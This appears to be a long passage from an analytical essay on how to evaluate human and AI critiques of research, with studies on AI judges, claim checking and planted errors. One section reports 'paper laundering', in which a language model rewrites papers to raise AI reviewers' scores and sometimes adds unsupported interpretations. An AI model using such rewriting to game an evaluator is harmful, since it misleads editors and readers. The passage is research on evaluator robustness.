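Giving the judge the manuscript changed almost none of its choices. This could mean that the AI reviews really were better in nearly every pair, or that the judge made little use of the manuscript. One way to distinguish these explanations is to insert a serious false claim into the AI review in each pair and see how often the judge switches to the other review. If it still prefers the altered review nearly every time, its agreement with the earlier ranking is weak evidence about accuracy.

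Checking the claims is the most informative test because it doesn't depend on which review a judge prefers. A checker can confirm from the manuscript that a reviewer misread a table, but often can't tell from it whether a claim about the wider literature is true. A review with a lower error rate can also contain just as many false claims if it makes more claims overall. Suppose a human review makes 10 claims with a 6% error rate and an AI review makes 30 with a 2% error rate. Both contain 0.6 false claims on average, so an author would spend as much time on false claims with either review.

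The preferred reviews were therefore also the more accurate ones, which is some evidence that preferences can follow accuracy. But this compares the two groups of reviews as a whole, and the judge may have preferred the AI reviews for another quality, such as thoroughness. A better test would use pairs in which the human review had fewer incorrect claims. If the judge preferred the AI review just as often in those pairs, accuracy was probably not the reason.

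### Objections to the Harvard study

The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) raises two of the main objections in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* One is that the editors had not read the manuscripts as closely as the authors or dedicated reviewers would, so they couldn't really judge the reviews' scientific depth. The checks don't resolve this objection because, although the AI judge had the manuscript in one of them, no person who knew a manuscript well compared the two reviews of it. The manuscripts' authors would have been the obvious people to ask, since rapidPeer was already surveying them about the human reviews.

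The objection is stronger because, in the NeurIPS trial, people who hadn't reviewed the papers preferred padded reviews. The Harvard editors could have made the same mistake. The length check can't be repeated on the editors' choices alone because ten pairs are too few.

Li also objects, citing Baumann and colleagues, that AI models think alike. Their paper is relevant, but it came out months earlier and concerns AI models that review papers, not models that judge reviews, so it doesn't criticise the Harvard study directly. The researchers measured how similar reviews of the same paper were, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. On 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, AI reviews resembled each other more than human reviews did. The difference grew when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, leaving out the summaries and strengths.

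That result limits what King and Worthington's style check can show. Rewriting a human review in an AI's style changes the wording but keeps the human's choice of faults. If Claude and GPT-5.5 tend to select similar faults as worth mentioning, GPT-5.5 will still favour Claude's review. The editors' choices are the best evidence against this explanation, because people don't share the models' training. But the editors were also the judges who knew the manuscripts least, so the two objections are connected.

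In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Hendrik Erz (2026) collects further objections from people who had gone through the study's appendix. They objected that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, that the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' subjects, and that an AI model had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews. King and Worthington describe the collection as ranging from statistical analysis to purely qualitative work, but a few qualitative papers would be enough to make that true. The result may therefore not apply to history or ethnography. The objection about criteria matters most for the rankings in separate areas, less for the overall ranking, and not at all for the check of incorrect claims against the manuscript.

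Erz doesn't think these problems make the AI reviews bad, and uses language models to review drafts because they are, in Erz's view, excellent at it. Li says that AI reviews are generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers", but the evidence is mixed. Authors at Review Commons favoured the human reviews, while respondents at AAAI-26 favoured the AI reviews on most criteria, as Li acknowledges.

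Li's practical concern may be the more important one. Journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30. rapidPeer asked its reviewers to be comprehensive and let authors ignore suggestions, so thorough reviews made little extra work for authors. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Their results are most relevant to helping authors improve a draft, which is rapidPeer's purpose, and don't show which review would help an editor decide what to publish.

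### Raising scores by rewriting

Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily an author could raise an AI reviewer's score, a practice they call paper laundering. They gave a language model the source text and an AI review of a paper, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The model ran no new experiments, and no person checked the result. Rewriting one paper cost about 25 cents.

The experiment used 60 papers, four versions of the instructions, two models to rewrite the papers and three to review them, for 24 combinations. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. The rewritten papers contained more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust". Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

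Part of the increase could be legitimate, since some of the rewriting may have made the papers clearer. But the added interpretations made the papers less accurate, and a good reviewer should have lowered the score for them. The reviewers were also older models than those in the Harvard study.

A judge of critiques could have the same weakness, and the editing test for human raters can reveal it. King and Worthington ran a partial version of this test when they rewrote human reviews in a different style, which didn't close the gap between the two kinds of review. Style could still decide the result between two similar critics, even if its effect is too small to close such a large gap.

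### Measuring shared information

All the methods so far ask a model for a verdict. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Xu, Lu, Schoenebeck and Kong instead use a language model to measure how much a critique helps to predict another critique of the same work. If two reviewers independently notice that a paper has no control group, each review makes the other easier to predict. Reviews that contain nothing specific about the paper don't help to predict each other.

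Language models are built to assign probabilities to text, so they can estimate this directly. For one critique and one reference, the score is:

score = log P(reference | critique) − log P(reference)

P(reference) is the probability the model assigns to the reference text before it reads the critique, and P(reference | critique) is the probability it assigns afterward. The average score over many works estimates the mutual information between critiques and references, I(X; Y), where X is the critique and Y is the reference.

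Suppose the reference's only point is that the study has no control group, and the model initially gives that text a probability of 1 in 1,000. After the model reads a critique that mentions the missing control group, the probability rises to 1 in 10. This is a 100-fold increase, so the critique scores about 6.6 bits, using logarithms to base 2. A critique containing only a request for more thorough evaluation might raise the probability to 1 in 500, for a score of 1 bit.

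Padding shouldn't raise the score, for a mathematical reason. If someone rewrites critique X as X′ without taking any new information from the work, then:

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Repeating a point, rephrasing it or making it sound more confident gives the model no new information about what another reviewer noticed. The guarantee applies to true probabilities, which a language model only approximates, so Xu and colleagues tested the measure. They used AI models to rephrase some reviews and added meaningless text to others. These changes could raise the scores GPT-4o gave as an ordinary judge, but the new measure was more resistant to them. It also matched human scores about as well as GPT-4o did.

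Pasting in the paper's abstract, as in some of the padded NeurIPS reviews, is a different matter. The abstract contains information about the paper, so it can help the model to predict the reference. A second version of the measure deals with this by giving the model the abstract in both cases:

score = log P(reference | critique, abstract) − log P(reference | abstract)

The critique now earns credit only for what the abstract doesn't already reveal.

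The measure has a serious weakness for anyone concerned with accuracy. Adding a further claim Z to a critique can never reduce the information it contains about the reference:

I(X, Z; Y) ≥ I(X; Y)

In theory, then, a critic loses nothing by adding guesses and gains whenever one matches the reference. The measure guards against empty words much better than against false claims. It also gives little or no credit for a real fault that the other reviewer missed, and rewards two reviewers for misreading a paper in the same way.

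If another AI model writes the reference, an AI critic can score well simply because models tend to raise the same points. A human-written reference reduces that advantage, but someone still has to check the truth of any claims the critic makes that aren't in the reference.

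## Checking a critique one claim at a time

The direct way to find out whether raters' preferences follow accuracy is to check the claims in each critique and compare the results with the preferences. Someone first splits the critique into claims. A person who knows the subject then asks up to three questions about each claim: is it correct, does it matter, and does the critic give enough evidence for it?

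Kim and colleagues used these three tests in their study of reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models. The scientist who checked this claim found the correction at lines 489 to 496 of the paper, so the claim failed the first test. GPT-5.2 objected that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100%. The paper did report them, but such values are a familiar measurement artifact, and two scientists judged the point too minor to belong in a review. A human reviewer of the same paper objected that the researchers had run a check on only 20 of 1,000 compounds. Both scientists accepted the evidence for this claim, since any reader can look up the two numbers.

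Checking whether a claim is true before judging its importance saves work, because graders don't have to decide how important a false claim would be if it were true. It also shows where a critique goes wrong. Suppose three critics review the same drug trial and all make the same two serious, well-supported claims. Critic A adds two false claims, critic B adds two nitpicks, and critic C adds two serious, true claims without evidence.

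| | Correct | Significant, if correct | Enough evidence, if significant | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Critic B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Critic C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A rater might well give all three critiques the same overall score, since each makes two useful points. The share of claims that pass all three tests is also the same. But the trial team would have to refute critic A's extra claims, could skip critic B's, and would have to investigate critic C's. A developer would also have to fix each critic in a different way.

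The results depend on how people split the critiques into claims. Kim and colleagues split human reviews at bullet points, paragraph breaks and words such as "first" and "second", so one claim could contain several statements. The scientists had to mark a claim incorrect if any part of its main point was wrong. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, a claim with three statements passes about 86% of the time. The AI critics had to write one main point per claim, which may have helped them slightly.

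A claim could also fail the first test without being false, because the scientists had to reject unclear claims and claims they had "any slight doubt" about. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which describes a system for checking review comments against papers, relabels the scientists' judgments to pick out the factual errors. Two of its authors rechecked 178 comments by hand, and their kappas with GPT-5.5's labels were 0.76 and 0.77. The scientists' kappa with each other was only 0.28. The comments and task differed, so these kappas aren't strictly comparable, but people probably agree more when asked only whether a claim is factually wrong.

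### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 claims

The 45 scientists in the study came from 25 institutions, and about half were faculty members. They spent 469 hours grading 2,960 claims about 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The human critics were the journals' own reviewers. The AI critics, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same unrevised manuscripts. The AI critics could read the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews. They were told to raise at most five issues per paper, all significant.

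After grading the claims, each scientist chose the best and worst human reviews of the paper. The table gives averages over papers. A claim passed all three tests if the scientist called it correct, gave it the highest of three significance levels, and considered its evidence sufficient.

| Critic | Correct | Mean significance of correct claims (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
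| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI critics were correct less often than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2 still led on claims that passed every test, because more of its correct claims were significant. The evidence test made little difference to this result, eliminating only 26 of the top-rated humans' 570 correct and highly significant claims and 1 of GPT-5.2's 260.

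### The preferred reviewers were more accurate

The human reviews that scientists preferred were also more accurate, by 13 percentage points. The best and worst human reviews differed more clearly in correctness than in significance or evidence. When each paper counted equally, the differences in those two were small enough to be due to chance. These results are some of the best evidence that an overall preference carries information about accuracy.

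But the same scientist made both judgments. Someone who dislikes a reviewer's tone may choose that review as the worst and be quicker to reject its claims. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when workers marked more factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic. The scientists had also spent about three hours checking the claims before they chose. Raters who give a preference after one reading know much less, so their preferences probably follow accuracy less closely.

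The study's data could show how much of the 13-point gap comes from having the same scientist choose the best and worst reviews and judge their claims. Two scientists graded 27 of the papers, so someone could pair one scientist's choices with the other's judgments of the claims. If the gap remained, a single scientist's impressions couldn't explain it. It would probably shrink, because when one scientist rejected a human reviewer's claim, the other usually accepted it.

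The preferred reviews also contained more claims, about 10 on average compared with fewer than 8 for the lowest-rated, so length may explain part of the preference.

### Why GPT-5.2 didn't win more often

If preferences followed the share of claims that pass all three tests, GPT-5.2 should usually have beaten the top-rated human. But the scientists judged its review as good as or better than the best human review in only 48.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 38.7% to 58.5%). The figure was about 30% for the other two models, although their claims passed all three tests at least as often as the top-rated human's. Kim and colleagues conclude that the overall judgments closely track the claim-level results. The two agree that GPT-5.2 is ahead of the other two models, but not on how the models compare with the best human reviewers.

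Part of the explanation is that the best of three reviewers is a hard standard. An AI critic as good as a typical human reviewer would beat the best of three humans 25% of the time and the worst of three 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 beat the best 48.6% of the time and the worst 73.4% of the time. These figures are somewhat generous because ties counted in its favour, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 is at least as good as a typical reviewer and fairly often the best.

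The limit of five claims is probably more important. Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI critics, but it can also raise their scores, because a critic that may raise only five issues will leave out the weakest. The human reviewers had no such limit and often listed typos along with serious faults. The total number of useful claims gives a different picture from the share:

| Average per review | Claims | Incorrect | Passed all three |
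|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 10.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Lowest-rated human | 7.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The top-rated human made about twice as many useful claims as GPT-5.2, but also slightly more incorrect ones and several minor ones. An author could reasonably prefer that human's review. Given these averages, many of the top-rated reviewers could have written a five-claim review in which most claims passed every test. GPT-5.2 made about as many useful claims as the lowest-rated human and half as many incorrect ones.

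Claude Opus 4.5 made as many useful claims as GPT-5.2, and its number of incorrect claims was only slightly higher, but the scientists were much less likely to judge its reviews as good as the best human's. Something else about the reviews must have affected their judgment, such as how important the best claim was or how easy the review was to read.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the rating sheet labelled the human and AI reviewers separately and the AI reviews had a distinctive format. This could have affected the overall judgments in either direction, since some scientists may have distrusted AI reviews and others may have expected little and been impressed. Hiding which reviews came from AI would have required both removing the labels and rewriting all the claims in one format.

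The format, with several sentences of comment on each quotation, may also have made the AI critics' claims look better supported. Yang, Thelwall and He (*Beyond Human-Likeness*, 2026) found that instructions can change a critique's form much more than its content. They compared human reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, a small open model. For 600 of the papers, they also told the model to focus on what expert reviewers look for, such as a problem's importance and whether the evidence supports the claims.

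The expert instructions raised the model's score for argument structure from 1.77 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, far above the human reviewers' 1.58. But the share of its objections about a paper's ideas, contribution or limitations rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human reviewers' 44.6%. Its questions also became less likely to suggest a concrete improvement. The exact figures are uncertain, because Gemma also did the labelling, and its labels for which objections contained reasoning matched people's only modestly. Labels from a second model, Qwen3-32B, matched people's more closely and supported most of the main differences between human and AI reviews.

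### Recurring mistakes of the AI critics

The scientists could add comments in their own words, and Kim and colleagues sorted 392 of these into 16 kinds of weakness and 6 kinds of strength. Five kinds made up about three-quarters of the complaints about the AI critics:

- They didn't know what is normal in the field (54 comments).
- They made harsh or unrealistic demands, or demands outside the paper's scope (46).
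- They said something was missing when the paper contained it (37).
- The three AI critics repeated each other (28).
- They were vague or wordy and didn't say what to change (24).

The most common complaint was usually about a criticism's severity rather than its truth. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. A fact-checker who knew only the manuscript would have accepted the claim.

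Scientists praised the AI critics mostly for laborious work, such as checking statistics (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

### Most claims come from only one critic

Kim and colleagues also compared every claim with the claims other critics made about the same paper. They counted two claims as similar if both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. There were 65,704 pairs, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. The researchers first tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones (its specificity). They then corrected its results with a standard formula:

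true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction matters most when real matches are rare. GPT-5.4 labeled 6.0% of the pairs from two human reviewers as similar, but the corrected figure was 3.4%, so about half of the apparent matches were probably mistakes. The corrected figure was 5.1% for pairs from a human and an AI critic, and 20.9% for pairs from two AI critics.

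Another human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the claims a given reviewer made, and one AI critic raised 27.1%. Three AI critics together raised 46.3%, although they commented on the same parts of the paper in 83.0% of cases. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI critic would therefore lose little variety, but replacing all three human reviewers would lose a lot. Biswas and colleagues report a similar impression among AAAI-26 programme committee members. Of those who responded, 46.6% thought the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it missed points a human would probably have caught.

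Agreement with a human reviewer was a poor sign of accuracy. About 26% of the AI critics' claims matched none made by a human reviewer, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the claims that did match. The difference could be due to chance. A grader who credits only the claims that appear in a reference critique would therefore reject many correct ones. The unmatched claims were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%), so a grader can learn a little from the overlap about which faults matter.

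### Letting an AI model check the claims

Checking claims by hand took nearly six hours per paper, counting the papers that two scientists graded, so Kim and colleagues examined whether AI models could apply the three tests instead. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other.

That figure, like the scientists' agreement with each other, mostly reflects the many correct claims. Of the 908 claims that two scientists graded independently, both accepted 743 and both rejected 36. GPT-5.4, the grader whose mistakes Kim and colleagues studied most closely, accepted 13 of those 36, more than a third.

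Technical language seemed to mislead GPT-5.4. It accepted an AI critic's claim that a paper's method was "mathematically impossible" because of a known problem with data that contain only proportions, but the method dealt with that problem.

GPT-5.4 also rejected 41 of the 743 claims that both scientists accepted, often because the paper answered part of the objection. For example, it rejected a human reviewer's request that a paper report sample sizes consistently throughout, because the paper usually reported them. Splitting such a claim into parts and checking each one might prevent this mistake.

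Kim and colleagues think GPT-5.4 was too lenient towards AI critics and too strict with people who wrote informally. Both scientists rejected 36 claims, 25 from AI critics and 11 from humans. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 10 of the AI claims and 3 of the human ones, but these numbers are too small to establish a bias.

The researchers used automatic grading to build PeerReview Bench, a test for AI critics based on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of a critic's claims that an AI grader passes on all three tests. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best claims that the critic also raises, where the best claims are those that passed all three tests. This measures recall only against what people found, and estimating how many faults everyone missed requires other methods. The benchmark combines the two in an F1 score:

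F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of only 26.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 75.5% and 38.4%. Their F1 scores, averaged over papers, were 41.4% and 50.9%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the precision figures are still worth comparing with the scientists' judgments of the same models:

| Critic | Passed all three, according to scientists | Passed all three, according to the AI grader |
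|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same reviews, because the researchers used a later version of the agent software for the benchmark. But that change doesn't easily explain why the gap is 29 points for GPT-5.2 and only 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Kim and colleagues advise caution when a critic and its grader come from the same model family. The benchmark's precision figures aren't a reliable estimate of the share of claims an expert would accept.

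For the same reason, we can't tell from the benchmark whether the limit of five claims made the AI critics look better than they are. When the researchers raised the limit to 15 in their own reviewing tool, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many claims and its precision rose slightly, to 95.5%. Another tool, OpenAIReview, had no limit and made nearly 19 claims per paper with Claude Opus 4.7. Its precision was 57.6%, compared with 71.5% for the same model under the five-claim limit.

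### Two studies with opposite results

King and Worthington found that AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of human reviews. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's claims failed the correctness test, compared with 7.7% of the top-rated human's.

The two studies compared AI with different groups of reviewers. King and Worthington included all the human reviews of their manuscripts, while the 7.7% error rate covers only the top-rated reviewer of each paper. The lowest-rated reviewers had an error rate of 20.9%, so GPT-5.2 may have been about as accurate as the average reviewer. This explains much of the conflict between the studies, but not why one found that the AI's error rate was a third of the human rate.

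They also used different standards. Checking a claim against a manuscript reveals misreadings, but the specialists could also reject a claim because it reflected a misunderstanding of a method or was unclear. AI critics are also weak on the conventions of particular fields. The papers were demanding too, averaging 5.5 supplementary files and nearly 300 code files. Kim and colleagues think their AI critics sometimes lost track of what they had read, which would explain why they reported things as missing. King and Worthington also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, as their critic.

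A third study supports the idea that the standard matters. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which is about recognising AI-written reviews, had Gemini 3.0 Flash check every claim in reviews of 30 papers submitted to ICLR 2021 for factual errors, ignoring questionable judgments. Human reviews contained 0.32 false claims on average, and AI reviews between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. A critic that says little of substance will make few factual errors, and *Sem-Detect* suggests that the AI reviews may have had fewer because they were more cautious and engaged with the papers more superficially.

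Whether AI critics are more accurate than people has no single answer yet. They seem to make fewer plain misstatements than ordinary reviewers, but the models in the study by Kim and colleagues made more claims that a specialist would reject than the best human reviewers did. The same specialists would have to check reviews from both studies to find out how much of this difference comes from the standard used.

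### Arguments that no fact settles

Critiques of philosophical or political arguments are harder to check, because people may never agree on whether the criticised conclusion is true. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that people can still agree on how well a critique attacks an argument. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each one from 0 to 1 on several scales:

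- **Centrality:** how much the argument would suffer if the points under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those points.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique's statements are true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism.

They also rated whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall.

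One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique objects that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave both critiques full marks for centrality, but for strength they gave the first almost nothing and the second full marks.

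A critique can also be correct without weakening an argument much. One text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly. A critique shows that voters may still have to think strategically. Four raters scored its correctness at 0.96 or higher but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because the claim about honest voting wasn't central to the text and the critique didn't fully refute it.

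The raters often couldn't decide whether a critique made a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. On approval voting, one rater scored centrality at 0.50 and strength at 0.67, while another scored them at 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly the same (0.34 and 0.32), so Cooper and colleagues use only the product, which estimates how much of the argument the critique refutes.

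False claims have a different effect here than in the three tests. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness but normally leaves its strength unchanged. A critique with one decisive objection and nine bad ones can refute an argument as fully as the decisive objection alone, though its overall score should be lower. Only one of its ten claims would pass the three tests. Strength is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the argument holds, but an author who has to answer every claim would get more use from the share that passes.

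### Scoring an AI judge against the experts

Cooper and colleagues use the ratings to test AI judges with two scoring rules. One applies to pairs of critiques of the same text. If the human rater gives them overall scores of 0.45 and 0.43 and the judge ranks them the other way round, the judge's error is the difference, 0.02. If the judge ties them, the error is half the difference, and if it ranks them in the right order, the error is zero. The rule averages the errors over the pairs for each text and then over texts. A judge's score therefore suffers little when it disagrees about two critiques that the human rater considered almost equal.

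The other rule compares the ratings directly. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the human's rating and the judge's:

error = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the human rater finds the critique too unclear to judge (a clarity rating below 0.5), the rule uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally.

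Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on the first Aunt Dahlia critique. It rated the critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while Cooper gave 0 for all three. Their other ratings agreed, so the error is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. Claude Opus 4 repeated the critique's mistake and praised the critique as insightful and free of errors.

GPT-5 was the best judge in these 2025 tests. Its average error was 0.080 on pairs, where random guessing had an error of 0.173, and 0.211 on the direct rule. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what AI judges can do now.

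The human results should last longer. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's average error against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with GPT-5's 0.208. In another test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, and could change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. A rater's average error against the group's final ratings was between 0.08 and 0.13 before the discussion and between 0.06 and 0.07 after it.

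Many of the large disagreements were about what a text or critique meant, or how much detail a refutation needs. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. The raters came to agree on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion, which is good evidence for the project's central idea. But the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper rated almost the whole dataset. People from different philosophical traditions might agree less.

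Even correctness can be a matter of opinion in this kind of material. One text argues that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only other people's actions can do that. A critique replies that a person born without legs seems as unfree to walk as someone whose government removed them at birth. Three raters scored the critique's correctness at 0.90 or higher, but Cooper gave it 0.34. Discussion couldn't resolve the difference, because it depended on how convincing each rater found the comparison.

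An AI judge could also score well on the dataset without following the arguments, simply by rewarding length and a human style. The long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. Comparing only critiques of similar length by the same kind of writer would help to rule out this shortcut.

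## Testing critics on errors planted in advance

Checking the claims in a critique shows how many of them are true, but not which faults the critic missed. Kim and colleagues could measure recall only against faults that human reviewers had reported, so a fault that everyone overlooked did not lower the AI critics' recall scores. Planting a fault in the work avoids this problem, because graders can then look for it in each critique.

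### How to plant an error

Planted errors should go into work that is otherwise sound. If the work already has a serious fault, a critic may report that one instead, and a grader who looks only for the planted error will wrongly mark the critic as having failed. For this reason *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI critics, uses only papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted.

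The error should also damage something important. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) gives the example of a short made-up paper that claims to prove that every method of looking up a number in a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons in the worst case. That is false, because repeatedly halving the list takes only about log₂ m comparisons, which for a list of a million numbers is 20 instead of 1,000. The error is indisputable, and it is severe because it destroys the paper's main result.

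Someone who didn't write the error should then confirm that it is real, that it matters, and that a reader could detect it from the text. They can also look for giveaways, such as a number that was changed in a table but not in the abstract. A critic could catch that by comparing the two numbers, without understanding the work.

Some critics should receive a clean copy, without the error. A critic that objects to everything will object to the altered passage too, and only the clean copies reveal this. One simple score is:

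score = share of altered copies where the critic objects to the passage − share of clean copies where it objects to the same passage

Suppose critic A objects to the passage in 60% of altered copies and 10% of clean ones, while critic B objects in 75% and 45%. B has the higher recall, but subtracting the second rate from the first gives A 50 points and B 30. The score doesn't include false alarms about other passages, so someone still has to check a sample of the critic's other claims.

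### Medical reviewers miss most planted errors

Medical journals tested their own reviewers this way long before anyone tested AI critics. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. No one commented on more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would help, and neither did.

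Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30%, according to the abstract as quoted on Chris Blattman's blog. More than 60% of reviewers caught the error found most often, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, so they must have caught most of the other errors much less often.

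Two groups of reviewers received training between the first and second papers. They then found about three major errors, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

Reviewers differed a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors each reviewer found in the first BMJ paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a little over half of the variation came from real differences between reviewers, including how well each knew the subject.

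Liu and Shah cite these experiments, along with one that Baxt and colleagues published in 1998, as evidence that flawed papers often get past reviewers. But missing most of the errors doesn't always lead to a bad decision, because an editor may need only one serious fault to reject a paper. In the BMJ trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors.

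### Highly rated reviewers found more flaws

A 1998 study by Michael Callaham of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues tested whether raters can recognise the reviewers who find more errors, which none of the results above shows. Over three and a half years, editors at a medical journal rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5. 124 of the reviewers also received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and the researchers counted how many of the flaws each reviewer reported.

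Among 124 reviewers, average rating had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws reported (95% confidence interval about 0.39 to 0.65), so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.28, so the ratings account for about 28% of the variation in flaws reported. Another way to picture its size is to pick two reviewers at random and ask how often the one with the higher rating found more flaws. If both measures follow a bell curve, the answer is:

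½ + arcsin(0.53)/π = 0.68

An editor who relied on average ratings would therefore pick the better error-finder about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

These are averages over many reviews, about ten per reviewer, and a single rating is much less informative. Callaham and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 between ratings of the same reviewer's work, which they interpret as meaning that the reviewer accounts for 20% of the variation. Statisticians more often read this kind of correlation directly as a share, which would make it 44%. On the first reading, an average of ten or so ratings has a reliability of about 0.72, and on the second about 0.89. The correlation between a single rating and the number of flaws would then be:

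- 0.53 × √(0.20/0.72) = 0.28, or
- 0.53 × √(0.44/0.89) = 0.37

With either figure, the higher of two single ratings would point to the better fault-finder only about 60% of the time. (This is a prediction from one review to the reviewer's work on another manuscript. A rating might say more about the faults in the very review that the editor read.)

The 0.53 may also understate how well editors knew their reviewers, because one manuscript is a noisy test of anyone's ability. If counts of flaws were as noisy as in the BMJ trial, where their reliability was about 0.55, the correlation between perfectly measured ratings and perfectly measured ability would be around 0.8. That figure is rough, since the noise estimate comes from a different journal and different papers. It still suggests that much of the unexplained 72% is luck rather than proof that editors were rewarding the wrong things.

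Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that editors recognised accuracy. Reviewers who write long reports probably mention more flaws, so an editor who simply liked length, as raters in the padding trial did, would tend to favour the better fault-finders. The reports could settle this, because anyone who had them could calculate the correlation that remains among reports of equal length:

(r_RF − r_RL × r_FL) / √((1 − r_RL²)(1 − r_FL²))

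Here R is the rating, F the number of flaws and L the length. If length had a correlation of 0.6 with both R and F, controlling for it would reduce the correlation between R and F from 0.53 to 0.27. We can't tell from the published abstract whether length mattered that much.

The count of flaws also measures only recall. A reviewer who reported eight real flaws and ten imaginary ones would outscore a reviewer who reported seven real flaws and no imaginary ones. The study therefore supports the view that editors prefer more thorough reviews, including those that find more real flaws, but it provides no evidence that editors penalised false claims.

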